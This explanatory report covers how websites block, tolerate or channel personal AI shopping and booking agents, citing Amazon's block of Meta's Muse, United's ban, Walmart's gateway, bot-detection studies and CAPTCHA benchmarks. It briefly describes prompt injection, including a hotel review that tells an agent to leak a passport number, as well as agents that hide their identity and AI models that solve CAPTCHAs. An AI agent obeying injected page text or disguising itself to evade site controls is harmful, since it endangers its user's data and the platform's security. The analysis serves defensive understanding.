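# Will platforms lock out personal AI agents? What two decades of fights over scraping predict

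## User-side agents and the three responses open to a platform

A user-side agent, or personal agent, is AI software that acts on websites or apps on one person's instructions and that the site or app did not supply. It reads pages, fills in forms, buys things and changes bookings, often with its user's own account. A platform is the website, app or operating system that decides who may use it and how. Platforms have fought over uninvited software since about 2000, when the software was mostly used for scraping, which means collecting prices, listings or profiles by automated means, usually in bulk and without an agreement. Agents revive that dispute, with the large difference that a customer has sent them.

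### One booking, four designs

For Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter chose a flight and told the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, to book it on Southwest.com. The reporter, who was already logged in there, watched the assistant go through the steps. That agent worked inside the user's own browser. The same booking could run through a browser on the agent company's servers, an agent built into a phone, or an interface that the airline publishes for software. The traveler may hardly notice the difference, but the airline's chances of recognizing or stopping the agent depend heavily on which one is used.

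When an assistant runs in the user's browser, the traveler's own computer contacts the airline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed jointly with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, describes how this works. The browser requests and displays a page, and the assistant acts on it. Perplexity's servers work out the next step but never contact the site. The password stays on the user's device, as does the cookie, a string of characters that the site issues at login and the browser sends back with every later request so that the site recognizes the customer. Some page content does leave the device. The appeals court in Amazon's suit against Perplexity described the assistant as sending screenshots of the browser view to Perplexity's servers, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

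The airline therefore receives requests from the customer's usual internet address, with the customer's usual cookie. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to websites they had set up as traps. Agents running on the user's machine benefited from the good reputation of its address, and a browser extension such as Claude for Chrome could inherit the user's cookies. The researchers could still tell every agent from a human visitor, but for the local agents they had to rely mainly on small browser traits, most of which a site can read only after the page has loaded.

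When the browser runs on the agent company's servers, a computer in a data center contacts the airline. The traveler still uses their own login, either typing the password into the remote browser or letting the agent company store it. Meta (2026) gives its agent Muse a dedicated cloud machine that holds both the agent and the user's credentials. To the airline, this can look like a known customer signing in from an unfamiliar computer, as it would if someone had stolen the password. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was easy to identify in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues because it always came from the same network, reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels that no other tool had, and attached an identifying signature to its requests. Two other cloud agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, mostly connected through home internet addresses in the United States, which hid the fact that they ran in a data center.

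An agent built into the phone operates the airline's app for the traveler by reading the screen and tapping, as the assistant on ByteDance's Doubao phone does in China. The traffic comes through the airline's own app, where the traveler is already logged in, so the airline's servers get much the same traffic that a person would produce, from a device that may have been linked to the account for years. But the app can look for signs that other software is reading the screen or producing the taps. The maker of the phone's operating system decides how much the app can check.

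All of these are forms of screen scraping, which means operating a service through the pages or screens made for humans, often with the user's own password. The official alternative is an API, or application programming interface, a set of commands that a service publishes so that other programs can use it directly. In *Why AI shouldn't book your Flight*, a developer recalls a sales colleague asking whether their company's agent clicked through the website like a human to process refunds. The agent called the refund API instead. For a flight, the agent's server would send the airline the flight number, the passenger's details and a token, a kind of key that the airline issued after the traveler signed in and agreed. The token can carry scopes, or named permissions, such as "view bookings" or "make purchases". The airline then knows which agent is calling, for whom, and what it is trying to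 do.

That works only where the platform has built the interface. A proposal called WebMCP falls between the two approaches. A web page would provide functions that an agent in the browser could call, so the agent wouldn't have to search for buttons. Expedia and Booking.com are among the companies testing it, according to TinyFish's *The structured surface*, which also notes that an interface comes with terms and that the site can withdraw them.

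| Design | Machine that contacts the airline | Login | What the airline can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the user's browser | The user's computer | The user's own, through the browser's cookies | An ordinary customer visit, apart from small traits of the browser |
| Browser on the agent company's servers | The agent company's computer, sometimes behind a home address | The user's own, typed or stored remotely | A known account on an unfamiliar machine; sometimes a signature |
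| Agent built into the phone | The user's phone, through the airline's app | The user's own, in the app | App traffic from a familiar device, plus what the app can detect on the phone |
| Official interface | Usually the agent company's server | A token from the airline | The agent's identity, its permissions and each operation |

### Agents, crawlers and scrapers

A search crawler indexes pages so that a search engine can later send people to the site. A training crawler copies pages to train an AI model. A bulk scraper gathers data, such as a competitor's fares, for its operator's own use. A user-side agent, unlike these three, visits on behalf of a particular person who is waiting for a task to be done, and it often needs that person's account to do it. Cloudflare, a security company used by more than a fifth of web domains, now sorts automated visitors along these lines. Lee and Becker,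 in *Your site, your rules*, define an agent as automation acting on a person's behalf, usually in real time, and list checkout and price scraping as separate behaviors.

A platform-side agent is an AI assistant that a platform runs on its own service, such as a shop's own shopping assistant. The platform's bot defenses don't block it because the platform let it in. PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin, who call such assistants "bowling-shoe agents", after the shoes that customers must rent from the alley, and contrast them with agents that users bring along. They worry that the platform's agent may not act in the user's interest. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) asks more generally whether an intermediary advances its principal's interests or somebody else's. A user-side agent doesn't necessarily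 advance its user's interests either, because "user-side" means only that the platform did not supply the agent, and the company that did may have interests of its own. A company can also be on both sides, as Amazon is. It restricts outside agents in its store, but its Buy for Me feature purchases other brands' products on those brands' own sites.

Defenses aimed at scrapers also stop a customer's agent because most of them look for automation, and both scrapers and agents are automated. Many agents control a browser with Playwright or similar programs that scrapers have used for years, and cloud agents, like scrapers, connect from data centers or rented home IP addresses. The request doesn't show the purpose of the visit. A query for Tuesday's fares looks the same whether it is made for a traveler who wants to fly or a rival who wants the price list. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) treats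 identifying particular agents as a different problem from ordinary bot detection, partly because what an agent does on a page varies with its user's prompt.

The writer Molly White argued that any limit on bots will let some bots through and keep some humans out, and that a site can only choose where to set the cutoff (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Fighting bots is fighting humans*). Customers' agents make that choice harder, since a site that lets them in may have to let some scrapers in too.

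### Names, rules and barriers

The simplest way for a website to recognize an automated visitor is to read its user-agent string, a line of text that any browser or program can send to identify itself. For example, OpenAI's fetcher for live requests includes "ChatGPT-User/1.0" in its string. But a program can send a false string. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, notes that any scraper can claim to be Chrome, and that Amazon's core complaint about Comet was that it did so. Perplexity had earlier declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

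A site can attach instructions to those names in robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated visitors should stay away from which pages. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary. When Fayolle and colleagues posted a robots.txt barring a standard list of bots and sent twelve automated tools to the site, only Scrapy, a scraping program that obeys the file by default, complied. AI companies also disagree about whether the file applies when a person has asked for the visit, so the same instruction can stop one company's agent but not another's that does the same job. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, according to company documentation quoted in Manic's *The AI User-Agent Landscape in 2026*, whereas Anthropic's equivalent obeys it.

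Terms of service are the contract that a platform offers its users. AEI's *The coming fight to define the agentic web* recounts that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents." Such a contract can't block a program, but the platform can enforce it against the customer who uses one. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. This works best behind a login wall, where the platform shows pages or functions only to people who have signed in. Most airline sites let anyone look up a fare, but travelers need an account for their bookings and miles. The login ties each request to an account that the platform can close.

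Web pages can expose an agent's user to prompt injection, which is text that someone places where an AI agent will read it, to make the agent obey someone other than its user. A hotel review might contain an instruction to send the traveler's passport number to a stranger, and an agent that mistakes the review for part of its task may comply. A site can also choose which visitors to attack. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists signs that give an agent away, such as its browser extension's identifier and forms that fill in instantly, and explains that an attacker who recognizes the agent's model can tailor the attack to its weaknesses. If an injection succeeds, an agent with its user's login can do far more damage than a crawler reading the same page.

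### Telling blocked from tolerated and channeled

A platform's announcements are a poor guide to how it treats agents. The website-auditing tool behind squirrelscan's *Agent Blocking* fetches a homepage as an ordinary browser, as OpenAI's training crawler and as Anthropic's user-triggered fetcher, then compares the results. This catches sites whose firewall blocks a visitor that their robots.txt allows. It reveals little about how a site treats an agent that identifies as Chrome, or whether an agent that can load the homepage can also complete a booking.

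A better test follows whole tasks. Fayolle and colleagues counted a visit as successful only if the agent submitted a form along with a code from the live page and the session's cookie. An observer could apply the same standard to an airline by giving a named agent a consenting customer's account and a fixed list of jobs (find a fare, book it, change the seat, cancel). A person would do the same jobs for comparison. The trial should run for several weeks, because at a company like Resy the agent might get a table but the customer might lose the account afterwards.

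A platform blocks agents if it forbids user-side agents and its measures stop them from completing most tasks that the person can complete. eBay's clause alone does not amount to blocking, because purchases would also have to fail or accounts be closed. A platform tolerates an agent if the agent works in the user's own session without permission and the platform does not effectively obstruct it. A platform channels an agent if it admits the agent through an interface on terms set by the platform or the law, such as identification, limited permissions or a fee. An observer can check for channeling by breaking a term, such as by leaving out the token, and seeing whether access ends.

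These tests don't fit accidental failures well. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) reports in *Обмеження та заборони* ("Restrictions and bans") that Muse ran into human-verification checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, and that the company said the checks weren't designed to stop it. Delta told reporters that it had no integration for booking through outside agents, but did not confirm whether it was deliberately blocking particular ones. The user's task fails whether or not the platform intended to block the agent. It seems reasonable to call such cases obstructed at first, and blocked once the platform knows of the failure and chooses to leave it in place.

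A platform's response can vary by agent and task, so one business can use all three. Digiday reported that Shopify, which runs the storefronts of many online shops, added a line to its robots.txt prohibiting agents from completing a payment without a final review step. The rule doesn't cover an agent that fills a basket and leaves the last click to its user. Lee and Becker announced that, for new domains from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with ads but still admit search crawlers. A shop could enforce a rule like Shopify's at checkout, ignore agents that browse its catalog, and take orders from a partner's agent through an API.

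By October 2026 the responses had begun to differ by sector. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, relays The Verge's report that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were blocking agents from customer accounts on security grounds, while Yelp would admit those that paid for its data licensing program. These policies may be opening positions in a negotiation, or they may last. The open questions are which response will prevail in which sectors, and how it will affect the safety of users, platforms and everyone else. The strictest response is not necessarily the safest, because a bank that blocks agents keeps out hijacked ones but also gives developers a reason to disguise their agents.

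## What platforms gain and lose by blocking agents

When a shop blocks an agent, the agent's user either places the order themselves or buys somewhere else. Whether the block pays depends largely on how many users leave and how much more the shop earns from a person shopping directly than from an agent. Several large companies faced this choice in the autumn of 2026 and made different decisions.

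### Amazon and Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse on September 20, 2026, twelve days after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a pop-up that read, in part, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the news site GeekWire on Amazon's reasons: Meta had never told Amazon that Muse would shop there, Muse did not identify itself when it browsed, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, which Amazon said could create privacy and security risks.

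Apart from its contract with the customer, Amazon had few rules to invoke. It had been adding AI companies' bots to its robots.txt for some time, and Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported six additions in August 2025. But Muse had no name that Amazon could list there, as Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out. The federal anti-hacking law was no longer much help either, after Amazon's setback on appeal against Perplexity. Amazon could evidently still recognize Muse, perhaps because a browser on Meta's servers is easier to spot than one on a customer's laptop.

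The two companies' accounts of how the agent handles passwords can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Meta said at launch that the agent had no direct access to a user's password or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes a secure store in Meta's cloud that keeps the credentials where the AI model can't read them, which means Meta still has the password. This design makes it harder for a prompt injection to extract the password through the agent, but it doesn't address Amazon's other worry, that another company now holds the logins of many Amazon customers and could lose them all in one break-in.

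Meta responded to the blocks by arguing, in Neely's paraphrase, that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. Gruber similarly argues that Amazon would have no obvious way to stop a human assistant from shopping for an employer. But Gruber also suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's WhatsApp rules give some reason for the suspicion. They restrict outside AI chatbots, and the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into them, AEI notes.

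Amazon instead compares agents to the delivery apps that work with restaurants and the online travel agencies that work with airlines. In a statement about Perplexity's Comet, it said that outside shopping apps should likewise "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part. A spokesperson gave Forbes nearly the same sentence about Muse. Both comparisons are partly right. Muse acts for one customer at a time, like an assistant, but Meta runs it for many customers and could learn what they all buy. AEI's essay adds that a human shopper is slow, whereas an agent can run in many copies at once.

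The economists Fradkin and Imas propose, in AEI's summary, that users have a right to send an agent that works through their own browser and login, acts only at their direction, identifies itself and the person it acts for, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. Muse, as Amazon describes it, would not qualify, because it runs on Meta's machines and does not identify itself. AEI objects that such a right would have the government override private contracts, and that companies would have to rebuild their systems for outside software before anyone had settled the standards. These are fair objections to a legal mandate, but weaker reasons for a shop to refuse an agent that already meets the four conditions, because that agent uses the same pages as its user and needs no new system.

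With Buy for Me, Amazon itself sends an outside agent to brands' sites to buy products. By the standard Amazon set for Meta, each brand should know when Amazon's software is placing an order and should be free to refuse it.

### What other companies decided

Meta signed up other retailers rather than fight Amazon for access. They included Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, according to The Verge's report of October 17, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Shopify opened its network of storefronts to agents at about the same time. When Meta's Muse reached the UK in late November, it had eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's, and users had to authorize each purchase, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

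Walmart's terms are the most detailed. In October it launched Agent Gateway, which connects outside assistants to its online store, and by November 25 customers could use Muse to search its Black Friday offers. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can't access a customer's Walmart shopping history. A companion feature, Agent Profiles, lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order themselves. Agents never have access to the card details. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes these controls. It also reports that Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. She said Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

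In return, Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them, according to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026). A customer might believe that Muse has searched the whole store when it has only picked from Walmart's list. Walmart's control over that list makes Muse a little like a platform-side agent there, even though Meta supplies it.

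AEI calls eBay's ban on unauthorized buying agents "hard exclusion" and contrasts it with Shopify's review step and the shared protocols that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are developing. AEI noted that, as of February 2026, most retailers were not following eBay. Etsy, Target, Walmart and Wayfair had helped Google write its commerce protocol.

Yelp, which lists local businesses, lets agents in for a fee, but travel companies have been less welcoming. The Verge listed Delta among the companies that prevent agents from booking, although Delta had not confirmed a deliberate block. On November 11, United explicitly banned unauthorized agents from booking flights, checking passengers in and changing accounts (Slashdot, *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers*, 2026). United worried that an agent could expose sensitive personal information or make unintended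 purchases (Delaware Public Media, *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights*, 2026). It also believed that agents might violate Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules (Campbell, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, 2026). Because the ban covers only unauthorized agents, United can still approve particular agents later.

Sites sometimes block agents by accident. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, separates blocks for security reasons and blocks that a company sets by hand from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. Amazon, United, JPMorgan and Schwab have said they block agents, so their blocks are deliberate. The human-verification checks that Muse encountered at Walmart were apparently accidental. The cause is less clear at Cars.com and Amtrak, where users reported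 that agents had stopped working, which could mean a new policy or just a stricter setting in a bot filter. Counting such reports as decisions would exaggerate how many companies have chosen to shut agents out.

### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Platforms have serious security reasons to block agents. A prompt injection can hijack an agent that has a customer's login, and an agent that merely misreads a page can buy a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day. The platform often has to handle the resulting complaint. Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare sells protection to websites, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it is plainly right that a site can see the agent and not the person who sent it. If one Muse user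 commits fraud, a shop may have to choose between putting up with that user and refusing all Muse users. Cloudflare proposes a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stays the same for each customer of an agent, so that a site can act against one account.

Security is less likely to be a platform's real motive for blocking agents if a smaller remedy was available. Walmart's hidden card details and spending caps address much of what United says it fears, and Home Depot's terms address identification. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse altogether, and said in its statement that outside apps must accept a refusal as well as operate openly, so Muse would have had no right to shop there even if it had identified itself. This suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. Walmart needed time to build its gateway, and a company without one may want to block agents in the meantime.

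Amazon has commercial reasons to block shopping agents. It took in $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about 10% of its revenue, according to Forbes figures cited by TechSpot. Advertising probably makes up a much larger share of its profit, since online retail has thin margins. A sponsored listing earns money when a person notices it, and an agent that sorts products by price and rating may pass over it. The agent's company also learns what the customer compared and rejected, which Amazon would otherwise have kept to itself. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which blocked customers might use instead. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship. Neely says blocking appeals to platforms because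 it is cheap and gives them time.

### When admitting agents pays

A small model shows how these motives trade off. Suppose a platform earns a margin *m* on each order, plus *a* from advertising when a person does the shopping. An agent's order earns the same margin and no advertising, and it costs an extra *c* in support, fraud checks and server load. If the platform blocks the agent, a share *s* of its users leave and the others shop by hand. Per order, admitting the agent earns *m* − *c*, while blocking it earns (1 − *s*)(*m* + *a*) on average. Admitting pays if

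*m* − *c* > (1 − *s*)(*m* + *a*), or equivalently *s* > (*a* + *c*) / (*m* + *a*).

With illustrative values of *m* = $5, *a* = $3 and *c* = $0.50, the platform should admit agents only if more than 44% of the blocked users would leave. A *c* of 50 cents could mean that one agent order in 200 goes wrong and costs $100 to put right. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

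| Case | Calculation | Share of blocked users who must leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shop with advertising | 3.50 / 8 | 44% |
| Shop without advertising | 0.50 / 5 | 10% |
| Shop with advertising; agent company pays it $1 per order | 2.50 / 8 | 31% |
| Shop with advertising; shop pays the agent company $1 per order | 4.50 / 8 | 56% |
| Shop that keeps half its advertising income when an agent buys | 2.00 / 8 | 25% |
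| Listing site with advertising and no margin on orders | 3.50 / 3 | Over 100%, so admitting never pays |

Whether a shop gains by blocking agents depends mostly on advertising. A shop that earns only its margin on sales would lose money by blocking them even if only one user in eight left, whereas a shop that also sells ads could lose two in five and still be no worse off. If the agent's company paid the shop *a* + *c* per order, here $3.50, the shop would earn as much by admitting the agent as by blocking it, even if blocking drove no customers away.

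In practice, merchants may pay agents instead. PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. Such fees would give a shop with advertising more reason to block agents, as the fourth row shows. Small merchants may pay anyway because they need the customers, much as they already pay marketplaces and search engines, but Amazon has less need to pay.

Several of the autumn's decisions fit the model. Amazon, which has a lot of advertising income to lose, blocks agents. Shopify earns mainly from merchants' subscriptions and payments, and it lets agents in. Yelp resembles the last row because it earns little directly when an agent reads a review and recommends a restaurant, and it charges for access. Walmart also sells advertising, but it controls the list that Muse receives and could preserve part of that income by giving advertisers a better place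 on it. That would put Walmart closer to the 25% case than the 44% one.

The model fits airlines poorly. They sell few ads, so they should admit agents if *c* is small. United may think that *c* is large. If one agent booking in 20 went wrong and cost $100, *c* would be $5, the whole margin in this example, and admitting agents could never be profitable. Airlines also sell seats, bags and credit cards during a booking, and an agent told to buy the cheapest fare would decline them all. That income works like *a* in the model, though it isn't called advertising. Either explanation would make the model fit, but the model needs to be used carefully because one can find values afterward to justify nearly any decision.

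We know least about *s*, the value that matters most. Muse reached the top of the App Store in September (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026), but app rankings reflect downloads, not orders. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. That suggests agents will place few orders for now, so neither blocking nor admitting them has large effects yet. It doesn't show what people who do use agents would do if a shop blocked their agents. A shop could measure this better by blocking an agent for a random half of that agent's users and comparing what the two groups spend over the following months.

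The model omits several effects, some of which favor blocking agents and some of which favor admitting them. It counts a departing user as one lost order. If each user who left also took away another order they would have placed by hand, worth $8 to the shop, the threshold would fall from 44% to 22%. It also leaves out new customers. If admitting agents brought in 20 extra orders for every 100 from existing customers, the threshold would be 32.5%. On the other hand, agents constantly compare prices, and if this cut the margin on an agent's order by a dollar, the threshold would rise to 56%. The model also omits the longer-term danger Neely describes, that customers will get used to asking the agent first and the company behind it will start to take a cut.

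The share of customers who leave also depends on whether rivals admit agents. Since November, Amazon customers who want to shop through Muse have been able to go to Walmart, and Amazon's block loses it more sales with each additional retailer that admits the agent. If all the large shops blocked agents, few customers would have a reason to leave. An airline that is alone on a route can block agents and lose almost no sales, because its passengers have no other flight to book.

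## How websites detect automated visitors

Bot detection uses network, browser and behavior signals to infer whether a visitor is automated. Many sites buy it from a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers receive each request before the site does. No single signal proves that a person is at the keyboard, so the service combines several weak ones into an estimate.

### From address to verdict

Suppose a traveler's agent opens an airline's fare page. The detection service first sees the network address behind the request and can look up its owner and how earlier traffic from it behaved. Few people browse from a data center, so an address in one suggests a program. But a person using a VPN, which passes traffic through another company's servers, can have the same kind of address. An address on a home connection suggests a person, though a scraper may be renting it. An address's reputation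 reflects everyone who has used it, not just the current visitor.

A second clue comes from how a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection. It sends the server a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, and different programs send different lists. *Whose Agent Are You?* describes JA3, which condenses the list into a short code, and a later version, JA4, which sorts part of the list first because Chrome shuffles it. A service can use the code to catch a simple script that claims to be Chrome but sends a different list. This doesn't work on an agent that operates a real copy of Chrome, and unrelated programs often share a code.

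Once a page loads, a script on it can read the browser's fingerprint, which includes screen size, fonts, time zone and processor. These details can reveal that nobody is sitting at the machine. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that Meta's cloud agent Manus nearly always ran on the same kind of Linux machine, with no installed fonts and its clock set to universal time. However, the fingerprint describes the machine, not whoever is operating it.

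The script can also record behavior. In the same study, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while people's pointers moved across the page to reach it. People also typed more slowly and less evenly. Behavior is the only signal that relates directly to who is operating the browser, but it takes time to collect, and some people never use a mouse.

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains how the company turns such evidence into a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Cloudflare first compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives confident matches a 1. A machine-learning model trained on traffic from across Cloudflare's network produces most of the other scores. A cookie links one visitor's requests so that the model can assess them together, which reduces false alarms. Only large customers can get the full set of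 checks. Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* says the company uses several engines because known signatures catch simple bots, but detecting sophisticated ones requires machine learning and behavioral analysis.

Cloudflare labels visitors who score below 30 "likely automated", but each site's owner decides how to treat them. A news site might block only visitors who score 1, while a bank might make everyone who scores below 30 solve a puzzle to log in.

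### Why an agent in the user's browser is harder to detect

Unlike an agent on a rented server, an assistant in the user's own browser shares the user's IP address, cookies, fonts and connection code, so a detector must rely mostly on behavior and perhaps some traces of the assistant's software. A single visit may also combine human and automated behavior, as when a traveler compares fares by hand and lets the assistant fill in the passenger form.

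Wang and colleagues measured how much each kind of signal contributes to detection. They built a decoy website, ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They trained a program to identify each visitor. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and above 0.999 with behavior alone. Three agents that ran on the user's machine, including Claude for Chrome, shared browser fingerprints with one another.

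These results probably overstate how well detection works. The students used their own computers, so no student had the same fingerprint as an agent, whereas an assistant running in a customer's browser has the customer's fingerprint. Behavior was also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. The score from behavior alone fell to 0.63 when the researchers trained the program on shopping and forum visits and tested it on flight bookings. Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to 0.97, but they would help less against an agent that shares its user's browser. Behavior alone also needed about three minutes of observation to reach full accuracy, and most agents had finished the task by then.

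Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which stopped only Manus out of the seven agents. Manus had probably identified itself, since Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot. The controls also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the assistants in the browser still finished their tasks. These results reflect the protection a small site gets for free, and large customers have more tools available.

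Other studies also report high accuracy under narrow conditions. *Whose Agent Are You?* identified six agents, human visitors and older crawlers without error on its own test site, but its F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used an agent's clicks, scrolls and timing to identify which of 14 AI models was driving it. They reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 when every model used the same software to control the browser. Accuracy fell to near chance with different control software, and training on both kinds brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The method recognized models missing from its training data only somewhat better than chance. Such a detector therefore needs new examples whenever an agent company changes its model or its software.

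A malicious site that recognizes an agent can tailor an attack to the agent's model. *A Whole New World* points out that the site can also show the agent a different page from the one people see, so a user who checks the page by hand may find nothing wrong.

### CAPTCHAs

A site that is unsure about a visitor can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. AI models have closed much of the gap with people in under two years. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and the best agent 40.0%. Late that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported a 60% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages, according to *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026). These tests used different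 puzzles, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they leave little doubt that AI models are getting better at solving CAPTCHAs.

The puzzles are even less effective when a site allows retries. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that a model with a 60% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt gets through more than 90% of the time with three attempts.

Designers have responded with harder puzzles. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 that require spatial reasoning, such as steering a sofa around the corner of a corridor. Three of the researchers served as the human players and solved 94.1% of them, in 33 seconds on average, though ordinary customers might do worse. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, and at its highest reasoning setting it solved 83.2% of one of the three test sets. The gap may not last long, because the puzzles come from a program that can also generate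 endless training material. Training on such puzzles raised a small model's success rate from 1.6% to 33.1%.

Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle is more promising. When Song and colleagues also required a plausible record of clicks and drags, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed the check, and the best model scored 45.0%. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents. Both groups scored about equally on the CAPTCHAs but clicked in different patterns. On the 13 of 30 tasks where agents matched people's results, a program given a random agent and a random person could tell which was which 88% of the time if it saw how each worked, and 55% of the time if it saw only their results.

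That study comes mostly from employees of Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people from machines, but it also tested how well the method withstands imitation. A model trained on millions of human decisions passed as human in 44% of its runs on three tasks, compared with at most 20% for ordinary models. Checking the process therefore gives a site an advantage, though probably not a permanent one.

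Some sites use "invisible" CAPTCHAs, which score the visitor in the background instead of showing a puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* found large differences among five such products, including Roundtable's own.

A personal agent can also ask its user for help, which a scraper usually cannot do. In *AgentBay* (2025), a person who took over from an agent cleared the CAPTCHA in 15 to 20 seconds on average. This shows the site that a person was present for the puzzle, but not whether the person or the agent will make the next click.

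### False alarms in a million visits

Even an accurate detector can flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of human visits. It flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent visits and 9,800 of the 980,000 human visits. Of the 28,800 flagged visits, 34% come from people.

| Agents' share of visits | Agent visits flagged | Human visits flagged | Humans' share of flagged visits | Agent visits missed |
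|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% | 100 |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% | 5,000 |
| 30% | 285,000 | 7,000 | 2% | 15,000 |

As agents become common, a flagged visit is much more likely to be automated, although the number of people wrongly flagged hardly falls. But if the agents are personal ones, blocking them also turns away more visits that customers asked for. In the last row, a site that refuses every flagged visit turns away 285,000 of these, far more than the 7,000 human visits it refuses by mistake.

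It's hard to say which row describes a real site. Wang and colleagues cite an industry estimate that bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, and a Cloudflare figure that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of traffic to HTML pages in 2025. A third figure, sometimes misquoted as a share of traffic, is that AI bots visited 38.7% of the top million websites in 2024. All three figures include both personal agents and crawlers. The share also varies within a site, and could be far higher on a restaurant reservation page than on a help page.

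Challenging flagged visitors instead of refusing them turns away fewer people, but it also lets many of the detected agents through. If the site in the 2% case gave every flagged visitor a TuringSpace puzzle, about 9,200 of the 9,800 people would get through at the success rates that Ding and colleagues measured. So would about 14,100 of the 19,000 agents, if they all used GPT-6 Astra. The site would stop fewer than a quarter of all the agents and still lose nearly 600 people.

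Some customers are also wrongly flagged more often than others. Blind customers who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, navigate by keyboard and may never move the pointer. Some agents work from the same structured description of the page that screen readers use. Blind customers who are flagged can't see a visual puzzle, so they can't solve it to prove they are human. Customers who use a VPN have addresses with mixed reputations, and those who block scripts or delete cookies remove evidence that might have shown they were human. Suppose these groups together make 2% of human visits and the detector flags one in five of those visits. They would then account for 3,920 of the 9,800 false alarms, or 40%, while the false-alarm rate for everyone else would be 0.6%.

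The real figures could be better or worse than this example. The people in Wang and colleagues' study were all undergraduates, so the results are a poor guide to how often a detector would mistake a screen-reader user for an agent. A site could measure that rate by testing its detector on screen-reader users before blocking anyone.

### Cloudflare's defaults and its dispute with Perplexity

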